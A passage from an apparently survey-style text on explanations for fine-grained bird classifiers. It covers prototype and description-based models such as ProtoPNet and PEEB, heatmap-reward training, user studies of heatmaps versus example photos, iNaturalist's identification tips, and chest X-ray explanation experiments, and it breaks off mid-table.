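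A stricter test is to change what the explanation cites. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) took a model that had cited a racket's strings to identify it, edited the photograph to give the racket a solid surface, and asked again. The model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. An unchanged answer can be legitimate if other evidence supports it, so a model fails only if its answer or new explanation conflicts with the edited picture. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 out of 1.

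Editing an image can also separate properties that share a box. Covering a cardinal's beak removes both its colour and its shape, whereas repainting it black changes only the colour. The equivalent test for the phrase-critic would be to repaint the beak and rerun the bird classifier. If the cardinal score hardly moved, "because it has a red beak" would explain the classification poorly, even though it describes the bird fairly.

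## Bird classifiers that decide through written part descriptions

Researchers would need to repaint the cardinal's beak because a separate system wrote "red beak" after the classifier had chosen the species. Alternatively, the explanation can be part of the classifier. Such a classifier compares regions of the photograph with something a person can look at or read, then adds up the results to get the class score. The explanation lists the terms of that sum.

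### Patches that resemble training patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, did this with pictures alone. Their classifier, ProtoPNet, was published in its final form in 2019. It starts with an ordinary CNN, which turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells with a list of numbers, or vector, for each cell. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the vector of one patch from a training photograph of that species. For a new photograph, the network finds the cell closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance $d^2$ between them into a similarity:

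$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 to a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 to a Brewer's sparrow's head. These correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

To show the match, the program enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. It then crops the grid at the 95th percentile, as *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes. The viewer sees a boxed patch of the new bird beside a patch from a training photograph.

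The score does depend on this comparison, but it uses the distance between vectors, whereas people judge resemblance by eye. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) shows that changes too small for a person to see can make a trained ProtoPNet match its prototypes to arbitrary regions of a photograph. It also shows that JPEG compression can drastically lower the computed similarity of patches that still look much the same. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) reports people's judgments of 1,156 pairs of patches from several such classifiers. Some pairs with close vectors looked nothing alike, and most of the later methods did worse than ProtoPNet. This fits ProtoPNet's poor pairings on the computer-drawn birds.

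Even a convincing pair of patches doesn't specify which property they share, since two blue wings could match in colour, texture or outline. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training patches for each prototype, so that a viewer can notice what they have in common, such as the same shade of blue, but the viewer still has to put that property into words.

### Twelve matches added into a class score

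In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a classifier that identifies birds using written descriptions of twelve parts: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, eyes, legs, wings, nape, tail and throat. PEEB is a transformer, not a CNN, built from OWL-ViT, a model that finds objects named in a text. The language model GPT-4 wrote a short description of each part for every species, given only the species' name. For example, it described the cardinal's beak as "stout, conical, and orange".

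PEEB first computes a vector for every patch of the photograph. It compares these vectors with the twelve part names and keeps the best patch for each name. One small network then turns each chosen vector into a box for the viewer. Another converts the same vector into a form that PEEB can compare with the descriptions. The class score is

$$S_c = \sum_{i=1}^{12} v_i \cdot t_{c,i}$$

where $v_i$ is the converted vector for part $i$ and $t_{c,i}$ is the vector for the description of that part in species $c$. The dot multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The species' name appears nowhere in the formula.

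A made-up version with three parts and two species shows how the words affect the label. The photograph is of a western grebe:

| Part | Western grebe description | Match | Laysan albatross description | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | thin and yellow | 0.5 | long and pale | 0.5 |
| Throat | white | 0.6 | white | 0.6 |
| Eyes | bright red | 0.7 | large and dark | 0.2 |
| Class score | | 1.8 | | 1.3 |

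PEEB labels the photograph a grebe because that class has the highest score. Suppose the vector for the eye patch is (0.6, 0.5) and the vector for the grebe's eye description, "bright red", is (1, 0.2). Their match is 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. If someone changes the description to "black", with the vector (0, 0.2), the match falls to 0.1 and the grebe's score to 1.2. The label changes to albatross, although the photograph and the network are the same. The boxes also stay in place, because PEEB chooses the patches by part name, not by description.

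The table also shows why one species originally scored higher than the other. The beak and throat contribute equally to both scores, so the original lead of 0.5 comes entirely from the eyes.

In a real example, Pham and colleagues corrected a wrong label by editing the descriptions. The eastern bluebird is not among CUB's 200 species, and PEEB labelled a photograph of one "indigo bunting", another blue bird. The researchers copied the bunting's twelve descriptions, rewrote those for the throat and wings to fit a bluebird, and added the result as a 201st species. The match score for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74, and the label changed to "eastern bluebird" without retraining. PEEB gave that label a probability of only 4.45%, though, with the rest spread over the other 200 species.

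### Accuracy on CUB

Pham and colleagues trained PEEB on about 235,000 photographs of some 10,700 species, leaving out CUB's test photographs. This version identified 64.33% of the test birds in CUB. After further training on CUB itself, the best version reached 88.80%. In the paper's comparison, ProtoPNet scored 84.04% and the best classifier without built-in explanations 90.10%, so deciding through descriptions only slightly reduced accuracy. The comparison with ProtoPNet favors PEEB, which also learned from the large bird collection. A lower-resolution version of PEEB reached 86.73% with that collection and 77.80% without it.

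### Do the descriptions decide, or the names?

Earlier classifiers also came with written descriptions, and many used CLIP. In its basic form, CLIP compares a photograph with a phrase for each species, such as "a photo of a blue jay", and picks the species whose phrase fits best. Menon and Vondrick's 2023 method adds descriptions written by GPT-3, an older language model, and users can read the ones that best match the photograph as reasons for the classification.

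To find out whether these descriptions affected the label, Pham and colleagues swapped them at random between species:

| Classifier | CUB accuracy, correct descriptions | CUB accuracy, shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick, with species names | 53.78% | 52.88% |
| Menon and Vondrick, without names | 5.89% | 0.59% |
| PEEB, which uses no names | 64.33% | 0.88% |

When the text included the birds' names, swapping in wrong descriptions lowered the accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's method by less than a percentage point. In one example, the method still labelled a blue jay correctly after the swap, while PEEB changed its answer to "least tern". Plain CLIP, which uses no descriptions, scored 52.02%.

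When the researchers replaced common names with scientific ones, such as *Passerina ciris* for the painted bunting, accuracy fell to 7.66% for Menon and Vondrick's method and 5.95% for CLIP. These classifiers mostly recognised birds whose common names CLIP had learned from the internet. A list of matching descriptions beside the label would therefore explain the decision poorly, even if every description were true of the bird.

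PEEB passes the test easily, but it could hardly have failed. It defines each species only by twelve descriptions, so shuffling them is a bit like shuffling the labels. The accuracy of a classifier that represented each species by twelve nonsense words would also drop to chance. The test therefore shows that the text affects the label, but not that "creamy white" has its ordinary meaning in PEEB.

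### Whether the words keep their meaning

Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions of 20 bird species and found errors in 45% of the descriptions, including at least one for every species. The blue bunting has a blue belly, but GPT-4 called it "soft, creamy white". It used the same phrase for a quail with a cinnamon belly and a flycatcher with a yellow one. The classifier PEEB was trained on these descriptions, so it learned to match "creamy white" to bellies of several other colours. A user who sees a high score next to that phrase will naturally picture a white belly.

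The researchers found that replacing the wrong descriptions with corrected ones didn't help, because training had changed what some phrases meant to PEEB. So they revised the descriptions of only 17 species, chosen because they had phrases that PEEB responded to correctly. Accuracy on these species rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and on CUB as a whole from 64.33% to 65.14%. The 10.8-point gain is an optimistic guide to what better descriptions could achieve, since the researchers chose species for which revision was likely to work.

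A harder test is to remove every CUB species from training and then have PEEB identify them from their descriptions alone. Accuracy fell from 64.33% to 17.90%. Guessing would give 0.5%, so some of what PEEB learned about the meaning of the words does carry over to new species. The drop plausibly occurs because much of PEEB's accuracy comes from having learned which birds go with which particular set of phrases, so that the descriptions work partly as species names. A shortage of photographs can't explain it, because this training set was slightly larger than the one that gave 64.33%.

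PEEB's most attractive feature is that users can add a species by describing it. This worked for the bluebird, but the 17.90% result suggests that it often won't.

### Neural networks inside the explanation

Like a class activation map, PEEB breaks the class score into an exact sum, in this case of twelve matches, so a reader can see how much the "wings" term contributed without a deletion test. But the explanation covers only this last step, and doesn't show why the match for the wings is, say, 0.57. That value depends on three neural networks, which choose the patch, convert its vector and turn the description into numbers.

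Pham and colleagues checked PEEB's boxes by counting how often a part's box missed the point that people had marked in CUB. The nape's box missed in about two thirds of photographs. But boxes missed about equally often whether PEEB got the species right (16.1% on average) or wrong (16.5%). The researchers conclude that most misclassifications come from bad matches between patches and descriptions. The figures also mean that a well-placed box is hardly any evidence that the label is right. A network trained to imitate a larger detector draws the boxes, and the class score doesn't use them.

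The vector for a patch may also contain information from elsewhere in the photograph, as in the part-based transformers that Tomczyk and colleagues tested. PEEB still identified 45.44% of the birds when restricted to the part most often visible in CUB, and 37.02% when restricted to the least visible part. The vector for that one part seems likely to summarise much of the bird as well, since a birder would find it difficult to tell 200 species apart by one part. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that one part and its description are informative enough to produce these results.

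PEEB has no description for the background, so if it relied on water to recognise grebes, the water's influence would have to enter through a bird part. The explanation might then attribute evidence from the water to "legs". Pham and colleagues tested PEEB by changing the text, but changing the photograph, by removing the water or repainting the wings, would show whether each match depends on the part it names.

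PEEB also has to choose a patch for every part, even one that is out of view, and may add a positive score for that hidden part. The PEEB paper warns that CLIP-style text encoders, such as PEEB's, can mix up which adjective belongs to which noun and handle "and", "or" and "not" badly. A description such as "no red on the crown" is therefore risky.

### Training on sentences, then removing them

Sentences can influence a classifier during training even if it doesn't use them to make decisions. In their October 2026 comparison of caption-trained and ordinary classifiers, Kibria and Lafond used CUB and the ten human-written sentences for each photograph. They attached a language model, GPT-2, to a Vision Transformer (not a CNN) and trained the Vision Transformer to help GPT-2 write the sentences. Then they removed GPT-2 and trained the Vision Transformer to name species.

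The caption-trained network put less of its heatmap on the background than the network trained only on labels. The share was 61.4% compared with 68.5% for a heatmap that uses gradients, and 56.4% compared with 61.2% for one that doesn't. The caption-trained network was slightly less accurate, at 84.7% compared with 85.7%, though the margins of error overlap.

The background's share of the heatmap also fell when Kibria and Lafond repeated the experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, using machine-written captions that described the surroundings too. The drop on CUB is therefore probably not fully explained by the fact that the people who described the birds were told to ignore the background. Describing an object in words may require more detail about the object than naming it does.

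More than half of the heatmap still lay on the background in both CUB networks. GPT-2 is used only during training, so no phrase explains the classifier's label. Training with language may make the classifier rely more on the bird, but a user would still need another method to find out why it chose "grebe".

### Rewarding a heatmap in the right place

Vision-language models produce words along with the answer, and some researchers now train them to attend to the right region of the image as they write. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL this way, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering a question about a picture. They used 8,080 questions from a collection that includes CUB, each with a box around the region needed for the answer.

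Their heatmap estimates how much each image patch contributes to the answer by way of the written reasoning. It multiplies the attention from patches to reasoning words by the attention from those words to the answer. (Attention weights determine how much information one position in a transformer takes from another.) The reward for the heatmap is the share that falls inside the box:

$$R_{\text{map}} = \frac{\text{heatmap total inside the box}}{\text{heatmap total over the whole image}}$$

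A correct answer adds one point to the reward, and so does the right format. If 30% of the heatmap lies in the box and the model answers correctly in the right format, the total reward is 2.3. The model produces eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

The share of the heatmap inside the box rose from 19.26% to 30.08%, and the hottest point fell in the box 38.63% of the time, up from 24.49%. A version trained without the new map reward reached 25.32% and 32.58%, so the reward accounts for a little under half of each gain. The reward also raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, averaged over nine sets of questions.

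Gong and colleagues have some evidence that training changed what the model used, not only how its heatmap looked. When they added noise to the relevant region, the trained model's accuracy fell more than the original's, and when they added noise to the background, it fell less. This test doesn't involve the heatmap, so a cosmetic change to the map couldn't produce the result.

The map reward depends on where the heatmap falls, not on which words the model writes in its reasoning. If the heatmap is on a grebe's eye and the answer is right, the model gets the same reward for writing "black eye" as for "red eye". Routing the heatmap through the reasoning words is of limited help, because a transformer can carry visual information at the position of any word, including "the". None of the reported tests edits the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Twelve volunteers rated the explanations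 of ten examples, giving the trained model an average of 4.5 out of 5 and the original 3.6, but these ratings measure how plausible the explanations are. The reward probably makes the model rely more on the right region, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes the text faithful.

A controlled experiment from November 2026 gives more reason for caution. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothes onto unrelated backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually appeared with one class. They then trained a CNN and a transformer with various incentives to use the clothes. Incentives that acted on the heatmap moved up to 14 percentage points more of it onto the clothes, on average, but accuracy when the cue no longer matched the class improved by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that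 showed only the clothes improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although it helped less when the cue was a tint over the whole picture.

The images were small and synthetic, and the heatmaps were input gradients, so the numbers may not carry over to Saliency-R1. The results do show that a heatmap can improve a lot while the classifier's behaviour barely changes. Changing the training images was more effective than correcting the network's heatmap.

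Other groups reward boxes that the model writes into its reasoning. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) scores whether each mention of an object has a correctly placed box or point, and reports better results on counting and spatial questions. But *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that misleading text can shift a model's boxes, and notes that overlap scores alone can't show whether the image or the text determined a box's position.

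Some models that zoom in on a region hardly use it, and the way they were rewarded may explain why. Liu and colleagues blame a reward for including an enlarged region whether or not it showed anything relevant. They instead reward regions that are small and that let a judge model answer the question without the rest of the picture. They report that this made the visual part of the reasoning considerably more faithful. However, the new reward only requires the region to be informative, so a model could display an informative region and still take its answer from the original photograph.

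## What birders want from an explanation and how heatmaps served them

Merlin is a phone app, with over a million downloads, that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. It returns a list of likely species with example photos, but doesn't explain how it chose them. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 Merlin users to find out what explanations they would want. The interviews took place in July and August 2022 and lasted about an hour each. The participants ranged from beginning birders to people who worked with birds. Some built AI systems for a living, and two hadn't known that Merlin uses AI.

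### Four mock-ups for Merlin

Each participant saw three real identifications by Merlin: a correct one, a mistake that experienced birders also make, and a mistake that no person would make. The researchers added four kinds of explanation to each. The heatmap marked important regions in red. The example-based explanation showed similar training photographs of the chosen species. The concept-based explanation listed properties such as "long beak", with numbers for how much each counted for or against the species. The prototype-based explanation drew boxes on the user's photograph and matched each box with part of a training photograph, as ProtoPNet does.

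Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they made up all of these explanations and told the participants that they had. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what people like, but not of how well any real method works.

Participants disagreed more about heatmaps than about the other three kinds of explanation. Some found heatmaps fun, attractive or easy to grasp, and two liked them because they often used heatmaps in their own work. Others disliked them immediately, including one who felt that heatmaps should be about the weather.

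Ten of the 20 participants complained that the heatmaps were too coarse or uninformative. A common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird." These participants wanted a heatmap to pick out a few small features, the way a birder looks for a few field marks. Three people had a more basic objection, that a heatmap doesn't show why a region was important. One asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" A sharper heatmap would fix the coarseness, but it still wouldn't show which property of the region mattered.

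A few participants said the heatmaps helped them understand Merlin's mistakes. One of them, who also found the heatmaps too coarse, pointed to a marsh wren that Merlin had called a house wren. The heatmap hadn't highlighted the white eyebrow, which marsh wrens have and house wrens lack, and the participant thought this explained the error. The inference was reasonable, but the researchers had made the heatmap without access to Merlin's model, so it was no evidence of why Merlin had made the error. People can evidently find a heatmap's explanation of an error satisfying even when the heatmap has no connection to the classifier.

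Fourteen of the 20 participants liked the prototypes best. They liked them because birders also identify birds part by part, and because the boxes showed where each part was. They liked the part-by-part approach of the concept lists too, but wanted more specific terms than "white body", and several didn't know how to interpret the numbers ("Like is 1.7 good?"). The mock-ups may have made prototypes look better than they are, though, since a real ProtoPNet often paired patches with no bird part in common when Hesse and colleagues tested it.

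Kim and colleagues suggest that Merlin combine boxes with words. The app would draw boxes on the user's photograph, and tapping one would show the matching part of a training photograph with a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". This would give both the location and the property. Two participants who knew the research field also wanted to know whether such explanations would reflect how the app identifies birds, which a better layout can't guarantee.

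The most common reason for wanting explanations, mentioned by fourteen participants, was to get better at identifying birds without the app. Seven said they would use explanations to decide when to trust Merlin, and four wanted advice that would help them take better photographs. The interviews were open-ended, so these numbers include only the participants who raised each point. Convincing explanations of wrong answers are more harmful when users want to learn from them. One participant warned that learners might believe the wrong identification more readily and remember it.

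### Letting people filter, label and edit

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people get more out of explanations they can adjust. They recruited 24 people, six for each combination of high or low expertise in birds and in machine learning. All had an academic or research affiliation, so they were not typical app users.

Each participant tried mock-ups of heatmap, concept and prototype explanations for birds from CUB, and had to name the most and least important parts of the bird. The mock-ups came in a static version and three interactive ones. With filtering, a slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation by importance. With overlays, pointing at the explanation showed the name of a body part or its position on the bird. The third had six menus for editing the bird, for example to turn a red wing blue, which could change the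 explanation and the predicted species.

Overlays were the most successful. Participants found it easier to connect the explanation to the bird with overlays than with any other version, and generally preferred them to the static and editable versions. Filtering had more mixed results. Half of the participants said it made explanations less overwhelming, but on the questionnaire they rated it as giving more information than the static version. Filtering also replaced the heatmap's colours with a plain mask, so the slider wasn't its only difference from the static version.

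Editing helped participants the most but also caused them the most difficulty. Twenty of the 24 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used it to work out what a confusing concept chart meant. But 12 found it overwhelming. Six menus with two options each give 64 possible birds, and 11 people struggled to separate the effects of different edits. In 61 of 72 trials, participants dealt with this by undoing each edit before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the interface should enforce this.

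If the editing version were connected to a real classifier, users could repaint the cardinal's beak and see whether the label changes. The explanations in this study were mock-ups, so the results show that people felt they understood more, but not whether they would have understood a real classifier correctly. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that users might keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believed.

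### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People's opinions of an explanation don't reveal whether it helps them, so *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured their performance, in 19 studies with 50 online workers each. It tested an ordinary CNN explained with Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges comparisons with prototypes in a decision tree. On CUB, the four classifiers identified 74% to 82% of the birds correctly. The workers never saw a species name, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

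In the agreement task, workers saw ten photographs, each with the explanation for one prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. In the distinction task, workers compared explanations for four species and picked the correct one, which gives 25% for guessing. The results for birds were:

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked, classifier right | Correct species picked, classifier wrong |
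|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Workers who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps believed two thirds of the wrong predictions, almost as large a share as they believed of the correct ones. Overall, their judgements were right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

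The researchers call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who get an explanation tend to believe the prediction. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that the heatmaps caused the belief, because no group judged the predictions without heatmaps. (Such a group would have had neither a species name nor a heatmap to judge by.) People who can't tell whether a prediction is right may lean towards "correct" anyway. It is safer to conclude that the heatmaps hardly helped workers tell right predictions from wrong ones.

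Photographs of the predicted species helped more. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the share of predictions that workers judged correctly rose from 52.6% to 60.0% when they saw three of these photographs next to the Grad-CAM heatmap. This was mostly because they believed more of the right predictions, and they still believed 63.2% of the wrong ones.

Grad-CAM's seemingly much better result in the distinction task, 71.2%, depends on the classifier being right. The researchers also asked workers which species the classifier had chosen. When the classifier was wrong, workers with Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its choice 53.6% of the time but picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This is probably because the researchers put the four heatmaps on a common colour scale, so the heatmap for the classifier's choice was presumably often the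 brightest. Workers who picked the brightest heatmap would then tend to match the classifier's choice, whether it was right or wrong. A heatmap can thus show which species the classifier favours without helping people catch its errors.

One Merlin user said that a heatmap would increase their confidence by showing that the AI was "looking at the right things". The supplementary results suggest that this is a poor way to judge whether a prediction is correct. The hottest point of the heatmap for the predicted species fell on the bird in 92% of the photographs that the classifier got right, but also in 83% of those it got wrong. The workers' confidence in a prediction barely correlated with how well the heatmap covered the bird.

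Workers still valued explanations. For low-risk uses such as bird identification, they required an average of 6.2 percentage points more accuracy before they would switch to a model without explanations. But after the agreement task on birds, workers who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps rated their understanding of the method at 3.8, where 3 means fair and 4 means good, and lowered the rating to 3.3 when they learned their scores.

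*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* criticises how HIVE presents prototypes. The workers saw them sorted by species and without similarity scores, which isn't how many of these classifiers work. The HIVE researchers left out the scores because they wanted to know which patches people would call similar. The criticism is a reason for caution about the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree figures, but it doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

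### Heatmaps compared with similar photographs

A study from earlier in 2021, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, did include people who saw no heatmap. Its 320 participants, who had no special expertise, accepted or rejected a CNN's labels for photographs from ImageNet and from a collection of 120 dog breeds, which, like bird species, are hard for most people to tell apart.

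Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the CNN's confidence in that label. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a heatmap of the classifier, made either with Grad-CAM or with extremal perturbation, which searches for the small areas that best support the class. Another group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the picture, as measured by the CNN's features.

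| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet, and people with Grad-CAM did slightly worse on dogs than people with no explanation. On both, people did about as well with a heatmap that ignored the classifier as they did with Grad-CAM. So there is no sign that the information about the classifier in Grad-CAM heatmaps helped them.

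These scores come from an unusually hard set of pictures. In a third of them, the researchers had changed the pixels slightly to make the CNN give a wrong label, and in another third the CNN was wrong without these changes. Anyone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on ordinary photographs, with the CNN making errors as often as it does in practice. They compared people with a simple program that accepts a label if the CNN's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the program made the right decision 80.79% of the time, people with only the confidence score 84.79%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.77%. That is a real benefit, although the heatmap that ignored the classifier provided a similar one. On dogs, the program scored 81.14%. People with only the confidence score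 or with any of the heatmaps did worse, and only those with similar photographs did better, at 82.88%.

The similar photographs helped people with ordinary pictures of dogs but misled them when the researchers had altered the picture. For altered pictures, the photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a Gordon setter for a Bernese mountain dog, and people accepted the wrong label. A bird app could have the same problem whenever it confuses two species of brown sparrow.

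The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 experts in machine learning. The six who saw similar photographs made the right decision 76.67% of the time, compared with 68.00% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but there's no sign that expertise makes heatmaps as helpful as similar photographs.

In both HIVE and this study, example photographs improved people's decisions in cases where heatmaps helped little, although several Merlin users had called such photographs uninformative, partly because the app already shows some. Photographs probably helped because people could compare the animals themselves and get evidence about whether the label was right, while a heatmap only gives evidence about the classifier.

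Localisation scores did not reliably predict which heatmaps would help people. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between a heatmap's IoU and the accuracy of people's decisions was 0.22, and the correlation for the pointing game was no higher. The correlations were close to zero for dog images and for extremal perturbation.

### Teaching a person and auditing a classifier

Most of the Merlin users wanted to learn from explanations. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* describes an experiment on learning from explanations produced by the region-swapping method. Given photographs of two species, a program tries replacing each of the 49 cells in the first photograph's feature maps with each of the 49 in the second's, a total of 2,401 swaps. It keeps the swap that most raises the second species' score and repeats the process until the label changes, which took an average of 5.3 swaps for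 similar-looking species.

Twenty-six graduate students of machine learning each did about six teaching sessions. In each session, the student learned to tell apart two species named only "Alpha" and "Bravo". The student sorted nine training photographs with an example of each species in view, then five new photographs from memory. After a mistake in training, some students were told only that they were wrong, while others also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap or the regions that would have to change to turn one species into the other.

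On the new photographs, where guessing would score 50%, students sorted 71.09% correctly without an explanation, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 78.77% with the regions. The gain from no explanation to the regions is about 0.4 of a photograph per test. The paper reports that this gain is significant only at the 87% confidence level, short of the usual 95%, and that the regions' lead over Grad-CAM is significant only at the 51% level. So the experiment doesn't show whether the regions teach better than an ordinary heatmap. In an encouraging but very small follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, scores rose from 61.7% without an explanation to 72.4% with the regions.

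Even a large gain would only have shown that the regions are good for teaching. Auditing a classifier means finding out what it relies on and where it will fail, and the best explanation for that can be bad for teaching. Suppose a classifier recognises grebes only by the water around them, and is shown ten photographs of grebes, five on water and five on land. It gets the first five right and misses the rest. Someone who has learned "open water" from the explanation can predict all ten of these results, but would miss the five grebes on land. Someone who has learned "red eye" can identify all ten birds, but will be wrong about five of the classifier's results if they expect it to do the same.

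The unfaithful explanation, "red eye", would therefore get full marks in a teaching test, and "open water" would get them in an audit. In a teaching test, people name new birds without help, and the researchers compare their answers with the true species. In an audit, people predict the classifier's answers, preferably on photographs that separate the possible cues, such as one of a grebe on land. The HIVE question about which species the classifier had chosen comes closest to an audit, although workers could see the heatmaps for the photograph they were judging. Deciding whether to accept a label, as people did in the other tests, takes some knowledge of both the bird and the classifier's weaknesses.

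The region-swapping method could serve both purposes, because the regions come from the classifier's own features. But if the CNN had relied on water, the method would have taught students to look at the water. That seems to have been rare, since the chosen regions lay on the bird 97% of the time.

### iNaturalist and the written "why"

The largest attempt to explain identifications to nature observers in words comes from iNaturalist, a nonprofit platform where more than 3.7 million people record wild organisms. A computer vision model suggests a species for each photograph, and other users confirm or correct it. On June 10, 2025, iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to build generative AI tools. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that iNaturalist wanted to go beyond suggesting species and "offer a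 why as well".

Many users objected, worried about the energy and water that generative AI consumes, about invented identification tips, and about a tool that might devalue the work of taxonomists. Some said they would delete their accounts. iNaturalist apologised for communicating poorly and promised to drop the tool if it proved unhelpful or too flawed.

In October 2025, iNaturalist described a demo that would turn identifiers' comments into short tips, and it opened the demo to the public on December 3. iNaturalist (2025) explains on its forum that it started with about 1.27 million comments by 32 people, 28 prolific identifiers and four staff. It removed short comments and those on observations that nobody had identified to species, then kept only species with at least 50 comments from at least three people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized the comments for the top 150 species, with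 links to the originals. The demo was separate from the main site and its apps.

These remarks are a better source for identification than the sentences online workers wrote for CUB, because experienced people wrote them to settle what something was. But they mostly compare a species with whatever others had mistaken it for. For example, the tip for a ladybird, *Hippodamia convergens*, was to look for two converging lines behind the head. The species does have these lines, and they are easy to see in photographs. A user on iNaturalist's forum followed the tip and, after adding identifications to a number of observations, found that two close relatives can have the same lines. The tip couldn't rule out these relatives because the remarks had compared the species with ladybirds of another genus, *Coccinella*. The user probably made no mistakes, since the two relatives are over a hundred times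 rarer on the site.

Location causes similar problems. One contributor to the experiment mostly identifies common garter snakes on the Californian coast, where the snakes have red heads, so some of the contributor's remarks are wrong for snakes in the east. In the same iNaturalist forum thread as the ladybird user, a critic called some of the summaries "subtly misleading" in ways that only an expert would notice, and asked why iNaturalist didn't just quote the experts.

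iNaturalist has since moved in that direction, and its written explanations now come from a search of what people have said about a species. In early 2026, a post in the forum thread *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction* announced a search system for existing remarks that would neither summarise nor alter them. A user praised the new tips in the thread on iNaturalist's June 2026 updates. By late September, a forum thread about the "Identification Tips" search tool had 258 replies.

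Neither version explains why the computer vision model suggested that species. Gemini summarized people's remarks about a species, and the search tool finds such remarks. Neither version uses the user's photograph, the model's weights or its class scores. Every photograph that the model labels *Hippodamia convergens* would get the same tip, including one taken from an angle that hides the lines. The tip is similar in this way to a sentence from Hendricks and colleagues' definition model, which received only the label.

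The tip can still help a user check a suggestion. If the photograph clearly shows the area behind the ladybird's head and there are no converging lines, the user has good reason to doubt the label, whatever led the model to it.

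## Experiments that set visual explanations against text

The written tip about the ladybird's converging lines can help someone check a label, but a picture might help as much or more. The most direct comparisons of heatmaps and text so far come from medicine, where people decided whether to accept an AI's diagnosis of an X-ray or a skin photograph.

Some of the results should carry over to bird classification. The chest X-ray experiment used a CNN, Grad-CAM heatmaps and a text generator. The generator receives the image features and the predicted label, much like the one Hendricks and colleagues built for birds. The participants, like many birders, knew enough to question a label but not enough to be sure.

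Knowing the location is probably less useful for bird photographs than for X-rays, where a heatmap may be a better warning of errors. If an AI's suggestion is pneumonia but the heatmap marks a part of the lung with no visible sign of disease, a doctor has a reason to doubt the suggestion. A birder can already see where the bird is, and in the HIVE experiments the heatmap's hottest point usually fell on the bird even when the label was wrong.

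### Chest X-rays with a heatmap, text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with text, or with both. A suggestion named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right in 70% of cases. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, but the same CNN made all the suggestions.

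The text generator was trained on sentences from radiology reports. It receives the predicted finding as input, so it writes a justification for that finding whether or not the patient has it.

Three radiologists rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its information was clinically correct. These ratings don't measure faithfulness or whether the AI's suggestion was right. In one case the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and those explanations misled participants into agreeing with the AI. Below, "good" explanations are those rated in the upper half and "poor" ones are those rated in the lower half.

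Over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones and good explanations from poor ones:

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Text against heatmap | −6.2 |
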